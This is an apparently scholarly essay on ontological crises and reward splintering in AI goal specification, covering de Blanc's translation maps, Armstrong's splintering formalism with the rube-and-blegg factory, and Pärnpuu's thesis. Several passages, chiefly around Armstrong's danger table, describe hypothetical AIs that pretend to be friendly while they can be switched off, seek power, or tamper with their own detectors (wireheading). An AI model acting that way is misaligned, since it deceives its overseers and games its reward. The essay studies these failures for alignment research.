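An agent with common sense would decide that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus with six protons and that a bond was the sharing of electrons. It would then count those nuclei and bonds instead. *Utility rebinding* means using the terms of a new model to redefine the objects that a utility function counts. The aim is to find a general formula for doing this that would work for physics nobody has discovered yet.

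Arbital's claim that no candidate formulas existed seems too strong, since de Blanc (2011) had already proposed his translation map and Colthurst (2013) his averaging rule. But neither helps the diamond maximizer much. De Blanc's map might well match a six-proton nucleus and its electrons to the old carbon atom, because both predict much the same chemistry. However, it needs a finite list of states, and here each state would describe a whole universe. Colthurst's rule depends on the designer's meta-preferences, and he wrote that evolution had not given him the ones he would need to translate his values into the wave functions of quantum physics.

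Arbital suggests several directions for research instead of a formula:

- The designer could restrict the agent to models written in a language that people can search. A program would look for anything with the structure of diamond, such as objects bound to four others of the same kind, and would run again whenever the model changed.
- The agent could identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, although a picture has many causes, including the light and the camera.
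- The agent could keep a map with several levels, as an engineer does who thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing the alloy. The goal might then refer to diamond at a high level and stay in place while the physics underneath changed. At the time, nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such maps.
- The agent could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure. But it would first have to find them, and if its goal described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it would face the same problem again.

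Nobody appears to have published a general formula since. The closest later work is probably Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but it covers only models that make the same predictions, which nuclear physics and the old atomic theory do not.

The lack of a formula may matter less than it seems. A commenter on Arbital argued that the problem comes from the choice of example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which everyone agrees would be hopeless for real human values. The commenter suggested that a more realistic design would learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and could repeat this learning after its model of physics changes. Six months later, the commenter still thought the objection serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apparently reached it independently.

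This is a good argument against AIXI-atomic as a picture of how an advanced AI would fail. It also moves much of the difficulty into the learning process, which has to identify the programmers themselves, not just whatever produces the right images on the webcam. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, but thought this was a strange way to describe it.

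### Does the agent have a crisis at all?

The case of AIXI-atomic doesn't quite fit the definition of an ontological crisis. Its utility function assigns a value to every universe the agent believes possible, so the agent can always plan, and it finds no sign in its own reasoning that anything has gone wrong.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 typology of ontological crises had made this point four years before the diamond maximizer page. If designers specify an agent's prior and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. When evidence doesn't fit, the agent will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, model the evidence in terms of the old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does with its giant computer. In both cases the utility function still applies, but the goal may not match what the designers meant by it. The commenter contrasted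 this with de Blanc's agent, which explicitly moves from one ontology to another.

De Blanc's agent knows that it has no values for the states it now expects, so it can at least stop and look for a translation. AIXI-atomic gets no such warning, so only its designers can notice the mistake. The comment also weakens one argument against a fixed ontology, that it makes an agent less powerful. With unlimited computing power, an agent that believes only in classical atoms can still predict quantum experiments, because classical atoms can form a computer that simulates those experiments. A real agent wouldn't have enough computing power to do this.

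### How badly can a translation go wrong?

Armstrong wrote his typology to consider what happens if an approach like de Blanc's fails. He distinguished five outcomes and rated the danger of each.

| Outcome | Armstrong's note | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it cannot influence the utility | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
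| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can influence the utility | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added | The change is difficult to detect | Maximal |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a little noise added | Some precautions may still work | High |

He thought the first outcome was very unlikely because the AI's own observations and deductions would normally have caused the crisis, so it should understand the model it ends up with. For the second, he imagined a new utility function that gave wildly different values to states of a chaotic system that the AI could not tell apart or control. No action would then be better than another, and he expected the AI to become "catatonic".

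In the other three cases the AI can still pursue its goal, and Armstrong ranked them mainly by how likely people are to notice the change. An AI with a completely scrambled goal would still seek power and pretend to be friendly, but its goal might be so bizarre that people noticed something was wrong. They would be much less likely to notice if the new goal looked roughly like the old one, and because human values are complex, an approximate version of them could still be disastrous. The danger falls again when the noise in the goal is slight, since safety precautions the designers built into the utility function might partly survive. Only humans would see the change as noise, because the new goal would make perfect sense to the AI.

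Several commenters thought the less alarming grades were too optimistic. The commenter who had distinguished fixed from changing ontologies doubted that a bizarre goal would be easier to detect. An AI as clever as a person would realise that keeping people happy is useful for almost any goal while they can still switch it off. A scrambled goal would then be about as dangerous as a subtly altered one, at least for an AI of roughly human ability.

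The same commenter doubted that an AI with little influence over its utility would do nothing. It might act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it had more influence, or gather resources to find out whether it had any. Another commenter imagined an AI that cares only about moving a speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet that almost certainly doesn't exist, and argued that it would still take over the universe in case the planet did exist. A reply objected that in Armstrong's case influence was impossible, not merely difficult, and that an action which helped in some unlikely worlds would do harm in others. But an AI can hardly be certain that its influence is exactly zero. The example of AIXI-atomic supports the critics, since it acts entirely for the sake of worlds that its programmers would consider absurdly improbable.

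Another commenter questioned whether even an AI that could no longer make sense of the world would be harmless. Parts of the program might keep running without direction, although people imagine the AI collapsing like a confused human. If the AI had built a subsystem to manage its memory, for instance, that subsystem might end up controlling its behaviour once the main goal no longer favoured any action. The AI could shut down safely only if its designers had planned for it.

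Armstrong and his critics reasoned about idealised agents without experimental evidence, and their rankings of the outcomes depend on how closely anyone is watching. His concern about subtle changes holds up best, because the critics mostly argued that the other outcomes were worse than he thought. Human experience may also offer some support for it. When someone asked why people don't suffer such crises, another commenter answered that they do, but afterwards they judge the change by their new values and usually approve of it.

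### Goals whose object does not exist

In the cases so far, the object missing from the new model still exists. Diamonds are still hard and still sparkle after the discovery of quarks, and only their description has changed. But sometimes an object is missing from the new model because it never existed.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, calls such goals *warrantless*. One example is an agent whose task is to find its owner's sister when the owner doesn't have one. Another is a medieval machine for eradicating disease, built by people who believe that witches cause it. The machine kills witches as efficiently as it can and measures its success by the amount of disease that remains. Eventually it finds that killing witches makes no difference.

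When physicists replace a working theory with a better one, they usually have some basis for connecting old categories with new ones, such as carbon with six-proton nuclei. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine what could connect witches with bacteria, and compares the case to incommensurable theories, which lack common terms. Pärnpuu also concedes that the two cases may differ only in degree, since the atomic model was wrong too, though less badly.

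The two examples call for different responses. The disease machine's measure of success doesn't involve witches, so it can give up witch-hunting as a failed method and turn to fighting bacteria. If its designers had told it only to get rid of witches, it would have nothing left to do once it discovered there were none. The agent looking for the sister has no wider aim. Its utility function doesn't contain information about whether its owner wanted, say, company or a kidney donor and would be glad of a substitute, or whether only a sister would do.

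The methods described so far would handle the sister badly. If every state in the old model includes a sister, de Blanc's map must still match each new state to one or more of those old states, and the agent may end up treating an unrelated woman as the sister because she fits the old predictions best. An agent built like AIXI-atomic would instead give the same utility to every world without a sister, so by the argument about quarks it would act entirely on the small chance that she existed and never stop looking for her.

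Arbital describes a human version of this confusion. Someone who learns that the world consists of atoms may feel that it has no room for love, or even for people, because no arrangement of atoms they picture stirs the feelings that a person does. They mistake a new description of something for evidence that it doesn't exist. Having a utility function return zero whenever its object can't be found is the same mistake in the case of diamonds, which still exist, although it would be reasonable for witches, which don't.

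An agent could tell the two cases apart by checking how its new model explains the old evidence. Nuclear physics explains why chemists found carbon wherever they expected it by pointing to something that was really in their samples. If the owner believed in a sister because of a clerical error in a family record, the new model explains the belief by the error alone, and there is no sister for the agent to find.

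## How does a goal become ambiguous when features come apart?

The agent looking for its owner's sister finds nobody who fits its goal, but an agent can also find several things that fit equally well. Armstrong's 2020 post on model splintering explains formally how this happens. He defines a model much more loosely than de Blanc does, because he wanted the definition to cover gas laws and general relativity as well as systems that move from state to state in steps.

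### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong noticed that very different kinds of model have one thing in common. If you know some facts, the model lets you deduce others, at least with some probability. A weather model deduces tomorrow from today, and the gas laws deduce the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount. He writes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features. Each feature has a label and a set of possible values. For example, "Is the room empty?" takes true or false, and "room temperature" takes a positive number. A feature may also have several values at once or none at all. White light, for instance, has many frequencies and no height.

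E is the set of *environments* in which the model is valid. An environment is a combination of feature values, much like a state in de Blanc's models. Newtonian mechanics fails at extreme speeds, so its E contains only situations where relativistic effects are negligible.

If E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments, Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the world is in E₁, given that it is in E₂. For example, if E₂ contains every environment in which a certain flask is at twice normal pressure, and E₁ every environment in which the flask is hot, then Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the flask is hot, given that it is at twice normal pressure.

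A feature gets much of its meaning from its connections with other features, and none from its label. In this notation, temperature and the frequency of light are both just positive numbers. But if four features obey the gas laws under Q, they are related as pressure, volume, temperature and amount are, whatever they are called. A goal that mentions a feature therefore depends on that feature's connections too.

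### Refinements

A refinement of M is a new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} that covers at least as much as M and predicts at least as well.

Armstrong states the first condition using a map q from new environments to old ones, the same direction as de Blanc's φ. The map is defined only on a subset of E*, written E*₀, because the new model may include environments that correspond to nothing in the old one. It must send at least one new environment to each old one, and may send many.

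The second condition compares the models' predictions. To put an old question to the new model, we replace each set of old environments with all the new environments that q sends into it:

Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

M* is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity. Armstrong doesn't specify the mixture.

A refinement can be very modest, and sometimes only Q improves. Under a crude rule for light entering water, the angle of the ray inside the water is proportional to the angle outside, both measured from the vertical. Under a better rule, the sines of the angles are proportional. Both rules give about 7.5° for a ray that arrives at 10°, but at 60° the crude rule gives 45° and the better one 41°. Sometimes only E grows, as when astronomers apply Newton's mechanics to the whole solar system, not just the Earth.

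The gas laws illustrate a refinement that adds a feature. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, connects the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n of a gas, where R is a constant (and not a reward function). It treats all gases alike, which is roughly right under ordinary conditions. The van der Waals equation is more accurate:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here b is the volume that one mole of the molecules themselves takes up, which differs from gas to gas. Armstrong adds this molar volume to the old list of features. The full equation also includes a, which measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, but he leaves it out of his example. For one mole of gas in a litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal law predicts a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres for any gas. The van der Waals equation gives about 25.2 for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide.

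In this case q drops the molar volume. Two rooms that differ only in which gas they contain are separate environments in the new model, and q maps both to the same environment in the old one. Averaged over the different gases, the new predictions are at least as accurate as the old ones, so the new model is a refinement.

### Carrying a reward function over

Now suppose the agent has a reward function R on the old model. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new model that satisfies

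R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

R* must equal R composed with q wherever there is an old environment to compare with. Everywhere else, R* can take any value under the definition.

This freedom is often harmless. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep the pressure in a tank below 24 atmospheres. Its old model was valid only near normal pressure, so a tank holding a mole of carbon dioxide in a litre lies outside E*₀. But pressure is still a feature of the new model, so the obvious refactoring is to keep using it, which leaves the goal unchanged. The agent would have refused this tank under the ideal gas law, but will now accept it because it predicts the pressure more accurately.

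The trouble starts when a new model offers several features that could each continue the old one.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows Yudkowsky's example of an imaginary factory that handles two kinds of object. *Rubes* are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. *Bleggs* are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. In the factory, each kind's features always occur together.

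Suppose the designer thinks only about colour and gives an AI a reward equal to the number of red objects. The AI has better sensors, so its own model also includes texture, shape and glow. Let *red*, *smooth*, *cube* and *dark* each be 1 if an object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The AI might score each object by a weighted sum

α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark

and take the total over all the objects as its reward. A rube has all four features, so it scores α + β + γ + δ. A blegg has none of them and scores 0. The weighted sum is therefore a refactoring of the designer's reward whenever the four weights add up to 1, even if some of them are negative.

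The designer's own rule puts all the weight on red. Armstrong gives a much stranger rule that the AI could have learned from the same objects:

cube + 0.5 · smooth + 0.5 · dark − red

For a rube this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, which is correct, even though the rule gives redness a negative weight. The next table compares the two rules with a third that weights all four features equally.

| Object | Red only | Armstrong's mixture | Equal weights |
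|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The three rules agree on every object in the factory but disagree on all the odd ones. Showing the AI more rubes and bleggs won't help it choose between the rules, because every rube gives the same equation, that the weights add up to 1, and bleggs give no information about the weights. To determine the four weights, somebody would have to score at least three odd objects, such as three eggs that are like bleggs except that one is red, one is smooth and one is dark.

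The difference matters once the AI can change things as well as count them. Under the red-only rule, it gains a point for every blegg it paints red. Under Armstrong's mixture, it would instead paint the rubes blue, which raises each one's score from 1 to 2. A designer who tested the two AIs on ordinary stock would have seen no difference. Two agents could agree on every object in the factory even if one tracked only colour and shape and the other only texture and glow.

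A wrong weight doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Armstrong considers an AI that has learned the mixture and then sees an object in light so poor that it can make out only the colour, red. The rule puts a negative weight on red, but the AI can infer from Q that red objects are smooth, dark cubes, so it expects a score of 1 and correctly treats the object as a rube. The answer gets worse only as the correlation weakens. If one red object in ten were a furred, glowing egg and the rest were rubes, the expected score would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

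Features that never varied in training are harder to deal with. Armstrong imagines an AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing the humans with humanoid robots. Its training data included no robots, so nothing in the data counted against them. If *robot* is a feature that was always 0, the designer's rule could include any multiple of it, positive or negative, without changing any training score. Training puts no constraint on this weight, whereas the weights in the factory example had to add up to 1.

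The AI's own sensors can introduce a similar ambiguity. Suppose its model has five features for each object, and the AI then adds five more for what its detectors report about them. Because the reports are always accurate in training, the reward could be for red objects or for reports of red objects. An AI that followed the second interpretation would do best by tampering with its detectors. Researchers call this *wireheading*, and it was de Blanc's reason for not defining goals by sensor readings. Armstrong treats it as a splintered reward like any other. An AI could tell that its goal had become ambiguous if it noticed the two interpretations diverge, but not if it had only ever tracked the reports.

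### When new features leave a goal intact

New features don't always make a goal ambiguous. When the AI adds texture, shape and glow to its model, its list of possible environments grows to include some with blue cubes. But if Q gives those environments zero probability, the different weightings still agree in every environment the AI thinks can happen, and the reward hasn't splintered.

A feature can even become less clear-cut without causing trouble. Suppose the AI learns to distinguish four colours and finds that every rube is either red or reddish-purple, and every blegg is either blue or bluish-purple. The old word "red" no longer matches a single value, but the AI can count the red and reddish-purple objects together and get the same total as before. It would also get that total from shape or texture.

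The goal splinters when there is a real chance that the features will disagree. This chance depends partly on what the AI can do, which Armstrong's factory example doesn't bring out. Blue cubes are practically impossible in a factory where nobody paints anything, but an AI with a spray gun can make any number of them. So a goal that was clear enough for an AI that only sorts objects may become ambiguous when somebody gives the AI a new tool, even though the objects in the factory are the same.

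### Why the definition needs the word "natural"

Under the simplest definition, a reward would splinter whenever two of its refactorings disagree in some environment with nonzero probability. Armstrong shows that almost any reward would splinter under this definition.

He imagines a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, then adds one furry rube. There are now 1,000,000,001 red objects but only 1,000,000,000 smooth ones, so the goal has splintered by the simple definition. That seems reasonable, if a little strict.

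But suppose the extra object is an ordinary rube, with palladium inside. The AI could still use the rule "count every red object except that one". This is also a refactoring, because the rule gives the right total in all the old environments, where the object didn't exist. It disagrees with the plain rule about the new rube, so the goal has splintered again, even though nothing unusual has happened. The goal would splinter even if the old stock were just kept for a few more seconds, since another rule could count red objects only until noon.

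Armstrong compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, the reasoning that takes us from past cases to future ones. Goodman invented the colour "grue". An object is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two statements imply different colours for an emerald first examined after that date. In the same way, past rewards alone can't rule out an odd reward function.

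Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*, which must be simple to define and approximately match R composed with q on E*₀. The new model *splinters* the reward if there is no natural refactoring or if there are at least two that differ substantially.

This gives sensible answers in the factory. "Count the red objects except that one" is more complicated than "count the red objects", so an extra rube doesn't splinter the goal. "Red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" are about equally simple, so a steady supply of mixed objects splinters it. On AXRP, Armstrong described the same range of outcomes for concepts in general, where sometimes one extension is clear, sometimes several are possible, and sometimes there is a mix of the two.

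A feature can splinter even if no goal depends on it. To test whether a feature splinters, Armstrong defines a reward that is 1 when the feature has a certain value and 0 otherwise, and asks whether the new model splinters that reward. A model splinters if at least one of its features does. His example is total rest mass in Newtonian mechanics, where an object's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, a nucleus of heavy hydrogen is about 0.1% lighter than a separate proton and neutron combined. "Total mass" could then mean either the sum for the parts or the mass of the whole, and Newton's model gives no reason to prefer one, because the two are equal in that model.

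### What "natural" leaves open

Armstrong's definition now depends mostly on what "natural" means, and he concedes that it contains "caveats and weaselly terms". It leaves open how closely a refactoring has to match the old reward, how much two refactorings must differ to count as different, and what makes a refactoring simple.

He suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of giving a yes or no. With one furred rube among a billion ordinary ones, the degree of splintering would presumably be tiny. But how often features diverge today is a poor guide to how much the divergence could matter. An AI that counted red objects could paint a trillion bleggs red, turning a difference of one object into a difference of a trillion. A useful measure would have to account for what the AI can bring about, which the definition does not.

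Simplicity is a more awkward problem because it depends on which features a model has. Armstrong notes that a new model could record either the temperature or how far it is from some standard value, and that the choice matters a great deal. Suppose an AI learned to tidy rooms that were all at 20°C, and its old model ignored temperature. If it now adds the feature "temperature", the simplest refactoring is to keep rewarding tidiness alone. If it adds "divergence from 20°C" instead, rewarding tidiness minus the divergence is almost as simple, and this rule fits all the old rooms because their divergence was zero. An AI with the plain temperature feature could define the same rule, but it would have to include the number 20 and a subtraction. So the two AIs know the same facts about the rooms, but the goal may have one natural refactoring for the first and two for the second.

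Goodman's puzzle has the same structure. "Grue" sounds complicated to us because we define it using green, blue and a date, but for someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen", green would be the colour with a date in its definition. Any test of simplicity therefore assumes a set of basic features. *Human priors features and models languages and Solmonoff* suggests that people get theirs from the mental apparatus they need to cope with everyday life, long before they learn any formal reasoning. An AI with different sensors and tasks could easily end up with different features, so what is natural to the AI may not be natural to its designer.

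*Reward splintering for AI design* compares labels like "rube" to the *g factor*, a measure of intelligence that psychologists define by the correlation between different mental abilities. If a person is good at vocabulary but poor at spatial puzzles, no further fact settles which of these is the real g. On this view, redness and smoothness are not signs of some deeper property that would make it easier to choose between the candidates, so the question of whether a red, furred egg is really a rube may have no answer.

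A natural refactoring can also be wrong. A commenter on the 2020 post imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these two alone, so the correct rule is "sort every rube except that one", the kind of rule that Armstrong's definition excludes. The commenter concluded that the AI has to track enough features to notice when the natural extension is inappropriate. The exception is easy to state and justify if the AI's model includes "on display", but otherwise it looks as arbitrary as grue. So restricting the AI to simple rules is safe only if its model already contains the features that justify the exceptions people would make.

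*Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* describes less formally what a good extension should achieve. People who try to interpret an AI start with a complicated algorithm and look for a simple model of what it does. A designer who sets a goal does the reverse, starting with a simple model of what the algorithm should do and wanting the algorithm to follow it. If the algorithm has to depart from the model, it should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. Simplicity alone is not enough, because "Count whatever my detectors report as red" is a short rule, yet following it by tampering with the detectors would surely count as distortion. But distortion and manipulation are no easier to define.

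The formalism has weak points besides the word "natural". In slides for a talk on a version based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, Armstrong wrote that it handled changes of environment well. But he noted that it did not integrate features well or improvements to Q at all, so transitions between models were not so easy to understand. These gaps matter because a goal becomes ambiguous through its features, and the new model is attractive because its Q is better.

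### How does this differ from underspecification?

Machine learning researchers have names for similar problems. *Underspecification* means that a training procedure could return many predictors that perform about equally well. *Predictive multiplicity* means that a prediction problem allows competing models whose predictions conflict. A commenter on a later post by Armstrong and Gorman mentioned both and asked how model splintering differed. The commenter asked whether it was only the term people used when discussing alignment, or whether it meant that particular features failed to generalise, rather than the model as a whole. In the second case, the commenter wondered how a whole model could fail while all its features succeeded.

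The question appears to have received no direct answer, but an earlier exchange with Armstrong is relevant. Another commenter described a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. All the cats in its training pictures are black and all the dogs are white, so it learns to go by colour. When it is shown a white cat, it gets the answer wrong, but it hasn't refined its model. It has the same features and the same list of possible pictures as before, and only the pictures it is given have changed. The commenter therefore wanted to distinguish the effects of a change in a system's surroundings from the changes a learning system makes to its own model.

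Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. A designer might prevent surprises from outside by controlling the system's surroundings or teaching it to notice unfamiliar ones, but would have to change how the system learns to prevent harmful changes from within. The commenter agreed that the options may be much the same once the system is already in trouble.

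Much of this disagreement depends on what belongs in E. The commenter counted every possible picture, including those of white cats, so E could not grow. But Armstrong defines E as the environments in which a model is valid, and a model that identifies cats by their blackness is not valid for white ones. If E contains only pictures like those in training, adding white cats enlarges it. Armstrong lists moving from a training environment to a larger test environment as a kind of refinement, so his definition can cover the case. However, the person analysing the program decides where E ends. The program has no record of that boundary and will label a white cat as a dog without any sign of uncertainty.

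The commenter also pointed out that in many learning systems, from AIXI to most neural networks, the list of features never changes, and learning only adjusts the numbers that determine the system's probabilities. One can describe almost any system this way by putting every change into Q. Whether an AI has added a feature or only adjusted its probabilities may therefore depend on how someone chooses to describe it, and it would be hard to identify F, E and Q in a real network.

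In cases like the factory example, splintering is underspecification applied to a reward function. "Red only" and Armstrong's mixture perform equally well in training but disagree elsewhere, which closely fits the standard definition of underspecification. The requirement that a refactoring be natural has much the same role as the restrictions engineers place on the predictors a training procedure may return.

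Armstrong's account still adds a comparison between two models. In the designer's model, which contains only colour, "count the red objects" has one reading, and the designer has no reason to suspect a second. The goal is ambiguous only in the AI's model, which contains more features. Underspecification doesn't require an earlier model in which the goal was clear, so it is less useful for explaining how a carefully written goal can go wrong later without anyone changing it.

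The ambiguity is also harder to resolve because the rule is a reward and not a prediction. The AI can check two conflicting weather forecasts by waiting until tomorrow, but if two reward functions score a red, furred, glowing egg differently, examining the egg won't show whether the designer wanted it counted. The AI needs evidence about the designer, who may never have thought about such an egg.

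## Are these one problem or two?

The goal in the rube factory acquires too many meanings, while the goal of de Blanc's agent loses its meaning when the physics changes. Armstrong suggested in 2016 that such failures are the same problem. A commenter on his 2020 post thought they had different causes, and Pärnpuu divided the subject into five problems. Comparing de Blanc's definitions with Armstrong's settles much of the disagreement.

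### Extrapolating from partial data

In a 2016 note of only a few sentences, Armstrong describes an AI that has learned to behave well by relying on regularities in its environment. The AI may discover that these regularities were never what it took them for, which is an ontological crisis, or it may move somewhere they no longer hold, which leads to what he calls out-of-environment behaviour. Armstrong suggests that both errors are imperfect extrapolation from partial training data.

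The machine that prevents deaths makes this plausible. Suppose it has only worked in places where stopped hearts never restart. It might move to a hospital where surgeons restart them, or stay where it is and read in a journal that surgeons elsewhere do so. In the first case its surroundings change, and in the second only its beliefs do. In both cases it faces the same decision about the next patient whose heart stops, with the same past experience to guide it.

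By 2020 Armstrong was treating ontological crises as cases of splintering. He said he wanted one definition of a model that would cover almost everything because of the risk of such crises. He also used the move from classical to quantum physics to show how easily splintering goes unnoticed. AIXI handles this move well, lowering the probability of programs that imitate classical observations and raising that of programs that imitate quantum ones. But it adjusts probabilities like this after every observation, so nothing in its calculations marks this change as unusual. Somebody has to compare the old model with the new one to see the crisis, which is also how Armstrong detects a splintered reward.

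Armstrong has kept to this view. The host of AXRP asked him whether concept extrapolation applied only to learning something new about how the world works, or also to visiting a new place where things are slightly different. He put both on his continuum. In the slides for his talk on the category theory version, he lists *out-of-distribution* behaviour (behaviour on inputs unlike those in training) as the current machine learning version of the problem.

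Armstrong (2021) develops the argument furthest in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, which applies the formalism of splintering directly to ontological crises. A relation r links situations in the old model to situations in the new one. Armstrong proves that if r links every situation with nonzero probability in either model to at least one situation in the other, then a single underlying model can contain the features of both, with each model an approximate view of it. The number L(r) measures how far the two models' probabilities are from fitting together exactly. Someone who trusts the new model completely can attribute all of this error to the old one.

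Armstrong proposes L(r) as a measure of how severe a crisis is. He lists four elements of a crisis:

1. The new model is a completely different way of seeing the world.
2. The two models make similar predictions in standard situations.
3. They make very different predictions in unusual situations.
4. They disagree about how likely the unusual situations are.

L(r) combines the last three elements and ignores the first. For the first, he suggests an indirect measure, roughly how hard it is to express the old model's probabilities in terms of the new model's features. Anyone who thinks a crisis is a special kind of event would probably point to the first element as the reason, so L(r) leaves out the element in dispute.

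The breadth of Armstrong's definition also weakens the case for treating these as one problem. The definition covers both rewards with no natural refactoring and rewards with several, so it unites undefined goals with ambiguous ones largely by listing both. *Reward splintering for AI design* defines splintering more narrowly, as requiring that correlated features stop occurring together. The discovery of quarks would not count under this definition, because the properties by which chemists recognise carbon still occur together. Armstrong's slides, by contrast, count "the whole friendly AI problem" as a case of splintering. He was wary of such breadth himself, and warned in the 2020 post that something offered as a cure for everything cures nothing.

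### What happens to a system and what it does to itself

The commenter who described the program that mistakes white cats for dogs distinguished splintering, which a learning system does to itself, from leaving the training distribution, which happens to the system. The commenter also considered treating splintering as one effect with two possible causes. In that case, some of Armstrong's proposed measures of splintering would detect both causes, and others would detect only the system's own revisions.

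The commenter wanted the distinction to help with prevention. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent can do for itself once it suspects its situation is unfamiliar, ideally without anyone switching it off. The distinction matters less at that later stage.

The commenter gave another reason to treat the problems as separate. A system whose list of features never changes, such as the program that meets a white cat, can still fail in ways that clearly count as a splintered reward. It is harder to describe such a system as having an ontological crisis, although the commenter thought a determined person could do it.

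A goal can also stay well defined and still go wrong. To prevent reward splintering, the commenter recommended writing the reward function only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and making sure that every later model keeps those terms. This does guarantee that the reward always has a value. But it is close to the approach that de Blanc rejected, and it has the same weakness as the thermostat that lets the room freeze because there is a candle under its sensor, even though its goal is still well defined.

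After hearing Armstrong answer questions at a talk, the commenter suspected that he was mainly concerned with a third kind of change, in how people understand their own values. If people start to split an old moral word into separate meanings, the agent has to find out and decide what to do about it. This can happen even if the agent's physics and its list of features stay the same. The commenter also warned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he was thinking more about how to automate an agent's navigation of these situations, and that detection would be one part of this and a matter of degree. He didn't say whether he accepted the commenter's description of his aims.

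### Pärnpuu's five problems

In 2016 Pärnpuu had already argued that people were treating a family of problems as one. The thesis sorts these problems by what changes in the model and by what an agent needs to know to cope.

The first three are changes of detail, where the new model describes the same surroundings more finely or more coarsely. In the simplest, a *bridge law* connects an old category to a new one. For instance, the molecular theory of heat connects the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its molecules. The agent can keep its old goal by replacing the old description with the new one.

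*Multiple realizability* is harder because one category in the old model corresponds to many in the new one, and no single bridge law covers them all. This happens when pain involves different physical states in a person and a chimpanzee, or in the same brain on different occasions. More observation sometimes helps, because two people who burn their hands behave in similar ways. But behaviour can be a poor guide to what someone feels, so the agent may also need to understand the theory behind the categories.

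Pärnpuu considers *incommensurability* the hardest case. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu argues that Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motion of the planets well, but that their concepts have no logical relation and are connected only through the observations. An agent whose goal mentions mass could not carry the term from one theory to the other by logic or by collecting more data, and would have to understand both theories.

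The other two problems are changes of context. Pärnpuu illustrates a change of *environmental context* by widening de Blanc's corridor into a grid of four rows and four columns. The agent can still move only left and right, and it can reach the right end from any row. But if the top row has a fifth cell and the agent is in the second row, the end of its row is no longer the right end of the grid, and it can't reach the grid's rightmost cell.

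A wider context doesn't always matter. Pärnpuu describes an agent that helps a city's economy by driving people to work. If it learns astronomy and starts to judge its work on the scale of the universe, driving someone to work will seem to achieve almost nothing. This agent should ignore the added context, but a program that processes text should take punctuation into account once it learns about it, because a comma can change what a sentence means. Pärnpuu's test in both cases is whether the change preserves the intention behind the goal.

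The last problem is *social context*, where the meaning of a concept depends on how people use it. Some societies did not count slaves as persons, and a medical AI that defines humans biologically might endanger a patient with many artificial parts. An agent can learn about such concepts from people's language and behaviour, but it would learn very little from these sources about physics that nobody has discovered.

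Keeping the five categories apart is useful in practice because they depend on different evidence. Studying how people use the word "person" requires different methods from testing a theory of matter. But Pärnpuu doesn't regard the categories as sharply separate. Most real cases involve more than one, and Pärnpuu expects the problems to be unified eventually, partly because a single human brain deals with all of them.

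Pärnpuu also discusses Armstrong's 2016 note as an independent account of environmental context. Armstrong had offered it as a reason to think that two problems were the same, but Pärnpuu uses it to define one of five problems.

### Reading old values through a map

Despite these disagreements, in both formal definitions the agent values a new state by mapping it to the old model and using the value there. De Blanc writes the result as U ∘ φ, and Armstrong as R(q(e*)).

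De Blanc's map φ must cover every new state, while Armstrong's map q may leave some out. But q must reach every old environment, which φ need not do. The most important difference is that Armstrong takes q as given, while de Blanc has to construct φ.

What happens to a goal therefore depends on what the agent knows about the map.

| The map from new to old | The old values | Example |
|---|---|---|
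| The agent knows it for every new state | Carry over in exactly one way | A model that adds the type of gas |
| The agent knows it for some new states | Carry over for those states and leave the rest open | Mixed objects in the rube factory |
| The agent doesn't know it | Cannot carry over until somebody constructs a map | The five-cell corridor |
| No suitable map exists | Have nothing to carry over to | The owner's nonexistent sister |

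In the first row, Armstrong's equation R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) applies to every new environment, so only one function R* can satisfy it. One reader summarised splintering as dividing each coarse description into several finer ones, as when "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. Armstrong called this a good summary. But in an exact refactoring, his equation fixes R* even after such a division, because each finer description belongs to one coarse description and takes its value.

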